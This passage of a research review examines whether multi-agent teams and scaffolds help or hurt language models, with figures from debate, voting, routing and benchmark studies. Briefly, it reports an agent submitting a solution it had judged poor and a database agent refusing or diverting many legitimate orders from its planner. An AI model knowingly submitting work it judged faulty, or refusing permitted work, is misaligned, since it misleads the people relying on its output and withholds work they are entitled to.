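| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
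| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options explain nearly all of the loss for Opus 4.6, but something else about splitting the task must also have hurt GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The repaired version gave workers both the options and an instruction to consider them, so the instruction may account for some of the recovery.

A task can be split among workers who still see the original question. One version of the LangChain framework does this, and it lowered accuracy by 4 points on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, compared with 28 points for the version that hid the question.

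## Why can several agents do worse than one?

Several agents can do worse than one because each sees only part of the problem, and because agents can talk each other out of right answers. Coordination also uses up turns and tokens. Teams have done badly on tasks where each step depends on the one before, and have gained most on research that splits into separate questions. When all the agents are copies of one model with the same information, a plain vote over their separate answers usually does at least as well as a debate and uses less compute.

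### Four ways to arrange a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 |
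| Decentralised | Three agents read one another's messages over three rounds and settle on an answer | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator hands out work to three agents and reads their results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, but the agents also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks that require tools and many steps. One model was missing from two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and report matching the average number of reasoning tokens, but their efficiency figures imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens per task as the single agent. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra compute.

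The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
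| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In points, the largest gain was 28 and the largest loss was 40.

The researchers attribute the contrast to how well the work divides. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the step given to a third agent was necessary. In finance, however, one agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single agent had to work through these sources one at a time and covered them less thoroughly.

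Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, presumably because nothing in that setup catches an agent's mistake. According to the paper, they amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the record of tokens. Measured by failed tasks, the factor for independent teams is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

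### Where the 45% rule comes from

None of these benchmarks consists of simple tasks, since single agents failed at least 37% of the time on average. But the study's best-known result is a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This implies that they wouldn't help on simple tasks, where a single agent succeeds far more often than that.

The rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results that predicts a system's performance. Two of its 19 terms produce the threshold:

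performance = … + 0.040 × *N* − 0.236 × *P* × *N*

*N* stands for the number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, and *P* for the single agent's success rate. The formula measures both in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the predicted performance only while 0.040 − 0.236 × *P* is positive, so the threshold is

*P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

That is 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. That figure looks slightly low, because the single agents already averaged about 46%, but the uncertainty in the two coefficients matters much more.

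The first coefficient, 0.040, is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.487). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying it alone over that range moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above. The second coefficient is significant (p = 0.004) if the 260 results are treated as independent, but they come from six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble one another. When the researchers corrected for this clustering, the p-value rose to 0.105, and the interaction behind the rule was no longer significant.

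They argue that saturation survives the correction because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate does (p = 0.004). But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that systems do better on tasks a single agent is good at, which isn't evidence that teams do harm there. Another surviving term (p = 0.030) is more relevant, because it suggests that arrangements that amplify errors more do comparatively worse where the single agent is strong.

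The rule works better as a rough guide. In software repair and command-line work, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. However, each pair had only 20 tasks, and the published regression includes both benchmarks. Of the six benchmark averages above, only office tasks break the rule, because the decentralised team gained slightly at a baseline of 63%. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

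Three newer models also fit the rule. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and its best team gained 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 36% and 34% of the time alone, and their best teams each gained 14 points. The regression was less successful at predicting which team arrangement would work best. It predicted the hybrid arrangement for all three models, but hybrid was never the best.

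### A test with customers

Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer-service conversations in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They used τ²-bench, in which one model serves customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy, and another model plays the customer. They compared a single agent with a centralised team of three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that had sole access to the tools, and a policy advisor.

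The six models were mostly small or mid-tier, and the study covered about 7,950 conversations. In the main analysis of 12 pairs of model and domain, the team's success rate was lower by an average of 28 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). Of the 13 pairs that passed the basic checks for a working team, the team lost in 12 and tied in one. These are seven of the 13:

| Model and domain | Single agent | Team | Change (points) | Team conversations that ran out of tokens |
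|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, telecom | 94.7% | 23.3% | −71.3 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, retail | 80.0% | 25.3% | −54.7 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 | 18% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | 15% |

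The first two rows are the closest to simple tasks, and they show the largest losses.

The 45% rule predicted the right direction for all ten pairs clearly above the threshold, but so would a rule that a single agent always wins. For the only two pairs clearly below it, the rule predicts a gain, but the team lost 22 and 13 points. The tied pair, GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, was close to the threshold. That team gained 10 points when GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, so the result depends partly on which model plays the customer.

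Noise can make teams appear to do more harm to stronger agents in the table, because a single agent that scores well by luck will also show a larger apparent loss when a team replaces it. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its scores in the other two domains. They found no measurable relationship between capability and the gain from using a team. The estimated slope was −0.41 points of gain per point of capability, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so the study can't rule out a steep decline or a moderate rise.

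The team also had a serious flaw, because its planner never saw the tool schemas, which only the database agent had. Of the planner's orders to change a record, the database agent carried out just 25% exactly as written, though the researchers had set a requirement of 90% before the study. About 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. Gringras's workers similarly lost accuracy when the scaffold didn't pass on the answer options. In a small trial, showing the planner the schemas raised the share of orders carried out as written to 13 of 18, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix.

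Conversations that ran out of tokens account for about three-quarters of the average loss. The team's limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation. Without a limit, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite telecom team matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens, while the GPT-5 nano telecom team still scored 10 points lower. The researchers didn't remove the limit where the single agent scored above 90%. However, the Gemini 3 Flash telecom team succeeded in only a third of the conversations it finished, so the token limit was probably not its only problem.

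To separate the effects of planning and dividing the work, Yang and Shi had a single agent plan and review each step in one context, under the team's token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, this agent scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. It used nearly as many tokens as the team. The extra planning therefore didn't cause the team's loss in that case. This agent could also see the schemas, so the cause was either the division of work or the missing schemas.

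The team's extra checks didn't prevent many mistakes either. In 1,950 conversations per system, the single agent wrongly changed a record in 55 and the team in 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team never made a change the customer needed in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent.

Coding agents also seem to do much worse when they divide a job. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best ones "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work".

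### When discussion misleads

Agents can also make one another less accurate when each of them sees the whole problem. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes each round of discussion with two probabilities, *c* that a wrong agent becomes right and *m* that a right agent becomes wrong. As with the gained and lost answers in the first section, the net effect depends on how many agents are right to begin with. Discussion lowers accuracy when the share of right agents is above the conformity threshold, *c* / (*c* + *m*), and leaves accuracy unchanged at the threshold.

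Suppose a round of discussion corrects each wrong agent with probability 0.3 and misleads each right one with probability 0.1. Discussion then lowers accuracy when more than 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of the agents start out right. One round would lower accuracy from 95% to 87% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3) but raise it from 50% to 60% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3).

| Start | After one round | After two | After three |
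|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% | 69.6% |

Each further round brings both groups closer to 75%. The discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, but it still lowers accuracy at 95% because right agents outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

The calculation assumes that both probabilities stay the same in every round, however many of an agent's peers are right, which is doubtful for simple tasks. At 95% accuracy, an agent with a wrong answer will usually hear from several agents with the right one, and an agent with the right answer will rarely face a wrong majority. If five agents each had an independent 95% chance of being right and all adopted the majority's answer, accuracy would rise to 99.9%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller, but discussion doesn't have to make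 accurate agents worse. The formula also gives the average agent's accuracy, which can differ from the accuracy of the team's final vote.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measured these probabilities for Ministral, a small model. On hard MMLU questions, agents abandoned 14.8% of their right answers after reading their peers' reasoning and corrected 17.7% of their wrong ones. At those rates, the threshold would be about 54%. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, they abandoned 70% of their right answers. The paper attributes part of the damage in debates to the longer context, which can disrupt an agent's reasoning regardless of what its peers have written.

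Models also change their answers without any discussion. If an agent with 60% accuracy made a fresh attempt each round, 40% of its right answers would turn wrong and 60% of its wrong ones would turn right, with no net change. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tried to exclude such cases by looking at agents that kept their answers when they reflected alone and when they saw only their peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. Of 487 such switches on MMLU-Pro, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. On balance, reading their peers' reasoning didn't make these agents more accurate.

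### Debate against a plain vote

A debate between five agents begins with five separate attempts at the question. Taking the most common answer among separate attempts often improves accuracy by itself, so a debate that beats a single run may owe its advantage to the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows this with data from *Debate or Vote* (2025) by Hyeong Kyu Choi, Zhu and Li, averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark:

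| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.670 |
| Debate between five agents | 0.715 |
| Vote over five answers, no debate | 0.747 |

Debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single run, but about 3 points lower than a vote on the debaters' own first answers. The vote also takes less compute, because it needs only the first step of the debate.

The same problem affects many published gains. *PACE* re-examines nine studies, five of which compared teams with both a single run and a method that combines several samples. In 123 comparisons the team beat the single run, but in 53 of those its advantage disappeared against the combined samples. Across eight of the studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. This average doesn't represent the whole literature, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The ninth, which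 compared systems at roughly similar compute, favoured teams by 2 points. (A later section covers how to choose a baseline in practice.)

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. A single run scored 40.8%. A three-round debate between five copies scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy between the debate and the vote could easily be chance. When the program replaced every peer message in the debate with text about a different question, accuracy fell only to 55.0%. Most of the debate's improvement over a single run evidently didn't depend on what the agents told one another.

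The debate made unanimous agreement a less reliable sign of a correct answer. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

The result closest to a simple task comes from 35 GSM8K problems, where debate scored 77.1% and a vote 84.3%. The sample is very small, and this model misses GSM8K problems too often for them to count as simple. Even a vote is hard to justify on a task that the bare model gets right 98% of the time, because five samples cost about five times as much as one and can add at most 2 points.

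### What identical agents can tell one another

Suppose three copies of a model receive the question "What is the capital of Australia?" They have the same training and the same prompt. Their messages to one another come only from those sources and from chance, so they can't contain any new evidence about the answer.

*PACE* proves a general version of this. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the information that every agent receives, *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>K</sub>* the information that only one agent receives, and *H* the transcript of the discussion. The expression I(*Y*; *H* | *X*) is the information that the transcript adds about the answer for a reader who already has *X*. Then

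if I(*Y*; *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>K</sub>* | *X*) = 0, then I(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0

If the agents' private information adds nothing about the answer, their discussion adds nothing either. The proof assumes that no outside source, such as a tool, supplies new facts during the discussion.

The result concerns an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from *X*. Real models don't, so more steps of reasoning can help them. A discussion between agents is one way to add steps, but a single agent can also think for longer, or a program can take a vote. The proof doesn't show which of these works best with the same number of tokens, so that has to be tested in experiments like the ones above.

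Communication can add information when the agents know different things. Suppose three agents each hold one binary digit and must say whether the sum is odd. The answer depends on all three digits, so agents that share them can always get it right. If they vote without sharing, the majority will be wrong for some combinations of digits, however each agent chooses its vote.

Models can have trouble sharing information with each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave Llama 3.1 8B problems in which the right choice among four candidates depended on ten criteria. Five agents all saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. The other six criteria together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

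| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five agents with divided evidence, debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Five agents with divided evidence, vote without debate | 7.7% | 3,965 |

Debate did better than the vote, as the theory allows, but worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In 94% of the problems, at least one agent failed to mention some of its private criteria. For a model like this one, it is a mistake to split evidence among agents when it would all fit in one context.

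Splitting a task among agents makes more sense when one agent can't easily collect all the evidence. The finance tasks in the study by Kim and colleagues may be an example, since each agent searched different sources and had something new to report.

*PACE* names two other conditions under which communication might help. One is a team of different models, which may make different mistakes. In an exploratory test, mixing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B made the agents' errors less alike but improved the vote by only 0.3 points.

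The other condition is an outside check, such as a set of software tests, that blocks bad changes. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, suppose a check stops nine out of ten changes from right to wrong and allows every correction. The probability of misleading a right agent falls to 0.01, and the threshold rises from 75% to about 97%. A team that starts at 95% would improve to 95.6% in one round instead of falling to 87%. A single agent could use the same check, so a fair comparison has to give it to both.

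## When does scaffolding help, and do stronger models escape the harm?

Scaffolding helps most when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a record of earlier steps or a check on its code, and when the model fails often enough to leave room for improvement. Some strong models seem to escape the harm on easy tasks, but others don't, and a model's general ability poorly predicts whether it will. A system could avoid much of the harm by sending easy tasks to the bare model, as long as it rarely mistakes a hard task for an easy one.

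### What the scaffold supplied

Scaffolds have helped models that operate a computer by reading screenshots and clicking a lot. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu et al., 2025) presents desktop tasks at six levels of difficulty, from about 5 steps at level 1 to 45 at level 6. Without a scaffold, o4-mini succeeded on 18% of tasks at level 1 and 4% at level 6. Agent S3, a scaffold that plans ahead and checks intermediate steps, roughly doubled the level 1 success rates of o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Models without a scaffold often repeated the same wrong click or tried to save a file they had already saved, and a check after each step is well suited to catching both mistakes.

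A scaffold also helped a small model with office-style tasks that involve calling other programs. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Without the scaffold, the model kept losing its login credentials as the conversation grew, and it guessed command arguments instead of looking them up. The scaffold added two more copies of the model, one to summarise the history while preserving credentials and earlier results, and one to correct the code against the apps' documentation.

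Success rose from 5.4% (9 tasks) to 8.9% (15 tasks). All six extra successes came from the easiest third of the tasks, where the rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. The model solved none of the harder tasks with or without the scaffold. With a compressed version of the model, the scaffold nearly halved failures due to wrong arguments, but the model no longer solved the one hard task it had solved alone. The correcting copy couldn't see the history, so on long tasks it sometimes made up credentials when the main copy already had the real ones.

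In both studies, scaffolding helped most on the easiest tasks. But the bare models failed more than 80% of these tasks, so scaffolding had much more room to improve results than to worsen them. The gains therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that scaffolds hurt simple tasks.

Strong models can also build scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave builder models such as Claude Opus 4.7 a small sample of questions about what characters in a story believe, and let them write any code or prompts around GPT-5.4 mini. The best harness raised GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49% to 91%, and every builder set-up produced a gain. Most of the improvement came from replacing unreliable reasoning with ordinary code, using separate procedures for each benchmark, and strictly controlling the answer format. Encouraging the model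 to reason for longer contributed much less.

On one benchmark, whose questions follow templates, the best harnesses reduced the task to rules. That part of the gain reflects the builder's programming more than the smaller model's ability to reason with help. A travel agency couldn't write such rules for whatever its customers might ask. The remaining errors were concentrated in the hardest questions, including those with at least two layers of belief ("Where does Anna think Ben thinks the ball is?"). Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained less than GPT-5.4 mini.

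### Instructions as a substitute for missing information

If scaffolds work by supplying missing information, the same scaffold should help less when the model already has it. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested this on simulated banking conversations. Five models worked without a scaffold, with three "skill files" that described the procedures in plain language, or under a state machine (code that controls which actions the model may take at each stage). The models either received exactly the policy documents they needed or had to rely on an imperfect search.

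On average, neither scaffold improved success. The skill files made no difference or did harm for four of the five models when the models had the right documents, but made no difference or helped for four of the five when search was imperfect. Among tasks that only one of the two systems solved, the system with skill files solved 42.4% with the right documents and 62.7% with imperfect search (p = 0.016). Lim and colleagues conclude that the files substitute for information the model lacks.

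There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this shift. Worse search lowers the baseline, which leaves more failures to fix and fewer successes to break. If the files fix a share *f* of failures and break a share *b* of successes, then

tasks gained / tasks lost = (1 − *a*) × *f* / (*a* × *b*)

where *a* is the success rate without the files. The reported win rates imply that this ratio rose from 0.74 to 1.68, or by a factor of 2.3. A fall in *a* from 35% to 19% would produce the same increase even if *f* and *b* stayed the same. To support the substitution account, the data would have to show that *f* rose or *b* fell.

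The state machine lowered success for four of the five models. Its main job was to stop the model from changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, but it could misjudge which stage a conversation had reached and let the change through. When the researchers moved the same rule into the tools, so that a tool refused to make a change without verification, none of 467 changes was unauthorised and task success didn't fall. Such a check can add a safeguard without giving the model more instructions to read.

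### Strong models under different scaffolds

Elaborate commercial scaffolds don't necessarily beat plain ones. In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared them by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

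Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled the results many times to simulate repeating the experiment, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The transcripts suggest the extra structure has some drawbacks. In one run, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

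Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger differences in *Just a Wrapper?*, a 2026 analysis of public leaderboard results for 18 models. On each benchmark they mostly compared a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, although some used many more tokens. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. On one set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate.

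Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the benchmarks, whereas METR found no advantage over ReAct. These results are compatible because they compare Claude Code with different scaffolds. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, and a model that does badly with that format may still not need anything as elaborate as Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that all their comparisons depend on that general-purpose baseline. Neither analysis includes a bare model, so they show how much the choice of scaffold matters but not whether a scaffold is better than none.

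### The GAIA experiment

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions at level 1 and 86 harder ones at level 2, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct, a team with a planner, an actor and a rater, and a two-stage design in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out. These are the accuracies, leaving out runs that crashed because of a software fault:

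| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Team | Plan first | Level 2: ReAct | Team | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

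Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. He rejected this prediction because the largest gap, 28 points, was for Opus 4.7 at level 2.

That gap is probably overstated, and the scaffold's structure may not have caused it. The software fault affected only Claude models, mostly in the team and plan-first scaffolds. It tended to occur in long runs, which were probably on harder questions, so excluding those runs inflates the two scaffolds' scores. Counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. At level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the team and 6 for planning first, and much of that difference may come from the browser.

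The team and the plan-first scaffold had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. At level 2, their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini and less than 5 for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5. At level 1, they differed by 25 points for Haiku and less than 3 for each of the others. Haiku, the weakest model, was by far the most sensitive by this measure, as Starace originally predicted.

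GAIA has few simple tasks, but ten of the level 2 questions came with documents that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 handled perfectly in ReAct, with 30 correct attempts out of 30. The published differences imply these results for the other scaffolds:

| Model and questions | ReAct | Team | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, documents | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5, documents | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
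| Gemini 3.1 Pro, other level 2 questions | 149 of 228 | 164 of 228 | 193 of 228 |
| GPT-5.5, other level 2 questions | 167 of 228 | 174 of 228 | 184 of 228 |

Both models improved on the questions they had often missed and mostly did slightly worse on those they had always answered correctly. The losses are small enough to be chance, and a perfect score can't rise. Still, the results are consistent with a scaffold that fixes many wrong answers but breaks a few right ones.

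### Tolerance or lack of room?

There are two common explanations for why scaffolds seem to matter less for stronger models. One is tolerance: stronger models are better at ignoring clutter, so a scaffold breaks fewer of their right answers. The other is lack of room: stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a scaffold has less to correct. The formula from the first section shows how these differ. The numbers here are invented:

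| | Weak model | Strong model, same tolerance | Strong model, more tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the scaffold | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Right answers broken | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Net change (points) | +10 | −6 | +1.2 |

If limited room for improvement were the only reason scaffolds hurt performance, a scaffold that helped a weak model would eventually hurt a strong one. When a very accurate model performs no worse with a scaffold, that is evidence that the model can tolerate it.

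The best example of tolerance for extra tools is GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded on every task with both 8 and 128 tools, so the additional tools caused no failures. But tolerance doesn't depend only on general ability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when given a single unneeded tool. How developers train a model to use tools probably matters as well.

A third possibility is redundancy, where a scaffold stops fixing mistakes because the model already does what the scaffold supplies. In the factorial study of planning, memory and reflection modules, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 0.40 out of 1 whichever modules were present. That score left plenty of room to improve, so a lack of room can't explain why the modules didn't help. The 45% rule for teams of agents does concern room to improve, but its statistical support is weak.

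An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by first using separate runs to choose two sets of tasks for each model, one that it nearly always solves alone and one that it solves about half the time. Each model would then attempt its own tasks several times each with the same scaffold. If stronger models lose fewer answers on their easy sets, they tolerate the scaffold better. If they gain less on their half-solved sets, the scaffold has become redundant. If neither rate changes with strength, any difference in overall benefit comes only from how much room each model has to improve. Average scores on a shared benchmark can't separate these effects, because a task that is easy for Opus may be hard for Haiku.

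### Can a model tell when it needs a tool?

A system could decide for each task whether the model needs help, instead of using one scaffold for all of them. The simplest method is to tell the model to use tools only when necessary. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Its 2,250 main test tasks ranged from sums like 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places, which no model could have learned in training.

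With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The table shows how three instructions and a method called Probe&Prefill changed tool use and accuracy (in points), averaged over the six models.

| Method | Easy tasks: calls saved per task | Accuracy | Hard tasks: calls saved per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 0.09 | −0.3 | 0.04 | −1.9 |
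| "Expensive, use sparingly" | 0.55 | −6.3 | 0.35 | −11.1 |
| "Do not use any tools" | 0.72 | −18.1 | 0.69 | −41.4 |
| Probe&Prefill | 0.66 | −1.1 | 0.24 | −0.8 |

The mildest instruction changed little, and the stronger ones also suppressed calls that the models needed. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool was no better on average. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described the call without making it. Banning tools lowered accuracy by 18 points even on the easy tasks, so the tools were helping, and many of those tasks weren't simple for these models.

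For Probe&Prefill, Sun and colleagues recorded which training tasks each model failed without tools. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict those failures from the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads the prompt. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. If the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the program starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a statement that a tool is needed. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

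In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when models needed a tool with when they called one. They counted a tool as unnecessary for a model only if that model answered the question correctly in all ten attempts without one. Four small open models could then use a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

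On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone, while Llama 3.2 3B failed to call it on 75% of the problems it couldn't.

To locate these errors, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Just before the model began its reply, the two signals were nearly unrelated. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches occurred when the first probe had correctly identified whether a tool was needed but the model didn't act accordingly. When a program forced the model's action to follow that probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic but only from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions, perhaps because difficulty is harder to judge from a question's wording than from a sum's length.

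The probe results may not show that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it, as both papers describe. A probe can find a pattern in the hidden state, such as the size of the numbers in a sum, that the model never uses to judge its own ability. The practical result holds under either interpretation, but it requires access to the hidden state, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide.

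### Routing easy tasks past the scaffold

A router is a program that sends each request to one of several systems. It might be a probe, a set of rules or a call to a small, cheap model. The travel agency's router would send the question about Australia's capital to the bare model and a question about live fares to the model with tools.

Removing the tool goes further than Probe&Prefill, which discourages the call but leaves the tool schemas in the context. This matters for a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which made most of its errors without calling the tool. The prefilled sentence might help such a model by committing it to answering, but removing the tool deals with the problem directly and saves the tokens the schemas take up.

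A router can make two kinds of mistake, and they don't cost the same. If it sends an easy task to the scaffold, the system does no worse than it would have without a router. If it sends a hard task to the bare model, the task will probably fail. Compared with using the scaffold for everything,

change = *p* × (1 − *e*) × (easy loss avoided) − (1 − *p*) × *h* × (hard gain given up)

where *p* is the share of easy tasks, *e* is the share of easy tasks that the router sends to the scaffold by mistake, and *h* is the share of hard tasks that it sends to the bare model by mistake.

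Suppose 70% of the agency's questions are easy. The bare model gets 98% of these right, and the scaffolded model gets 95%. On the hard questions, the bare model gets 20% right and the scaffolded model 80%.

| System | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare model for everything | 74.6% |
| Scaffold for everything | 90.5% |
| Perfect router | 92.6% |
| Router with *e* = 10%, *h* = 5% | 91.5% |
| Router with *e* = 10%, *h* = 20% | 88.8% |

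With *e* at 10%, the router no longer improves accuracy once it misclassifies more than about 10.5% of the hard questions. It might still be worth using to save money, since nearly two-thirds of all questions would skip the scaffold. If the scaffold instead lowered accuracy on easy questions by 35 points, the average loss in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, even a router that sent every hard question to the bare model would be more accurate than using the scaffold for everything. The value of routing therefore depends heavily on how much harm the scaffold does.

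Routers can also choose among scaffolds. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five coding scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 software issues. The best one solved 147, and the five solved 184 between them. A router that always picked the right scaffold would solve 37 more issues than the best single scaffold. A real router would gain fewer, partly because some of the 37 were probably lucky successes. Five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more issues between them than one attempt.

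When a question's difficulty is unclear, the router should usually choose the scaffold. In the agency's case, sending a hard question to the bare model lowers expected accuracy by 60 points, while sending an easy one to the scaffold lowers it by only 3. The bare model should therefore get a question only if it is at least 95% likely to be easy, unless the savings in money and time justify more risk.

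## How can a baseline on simple tasks detect a regression?

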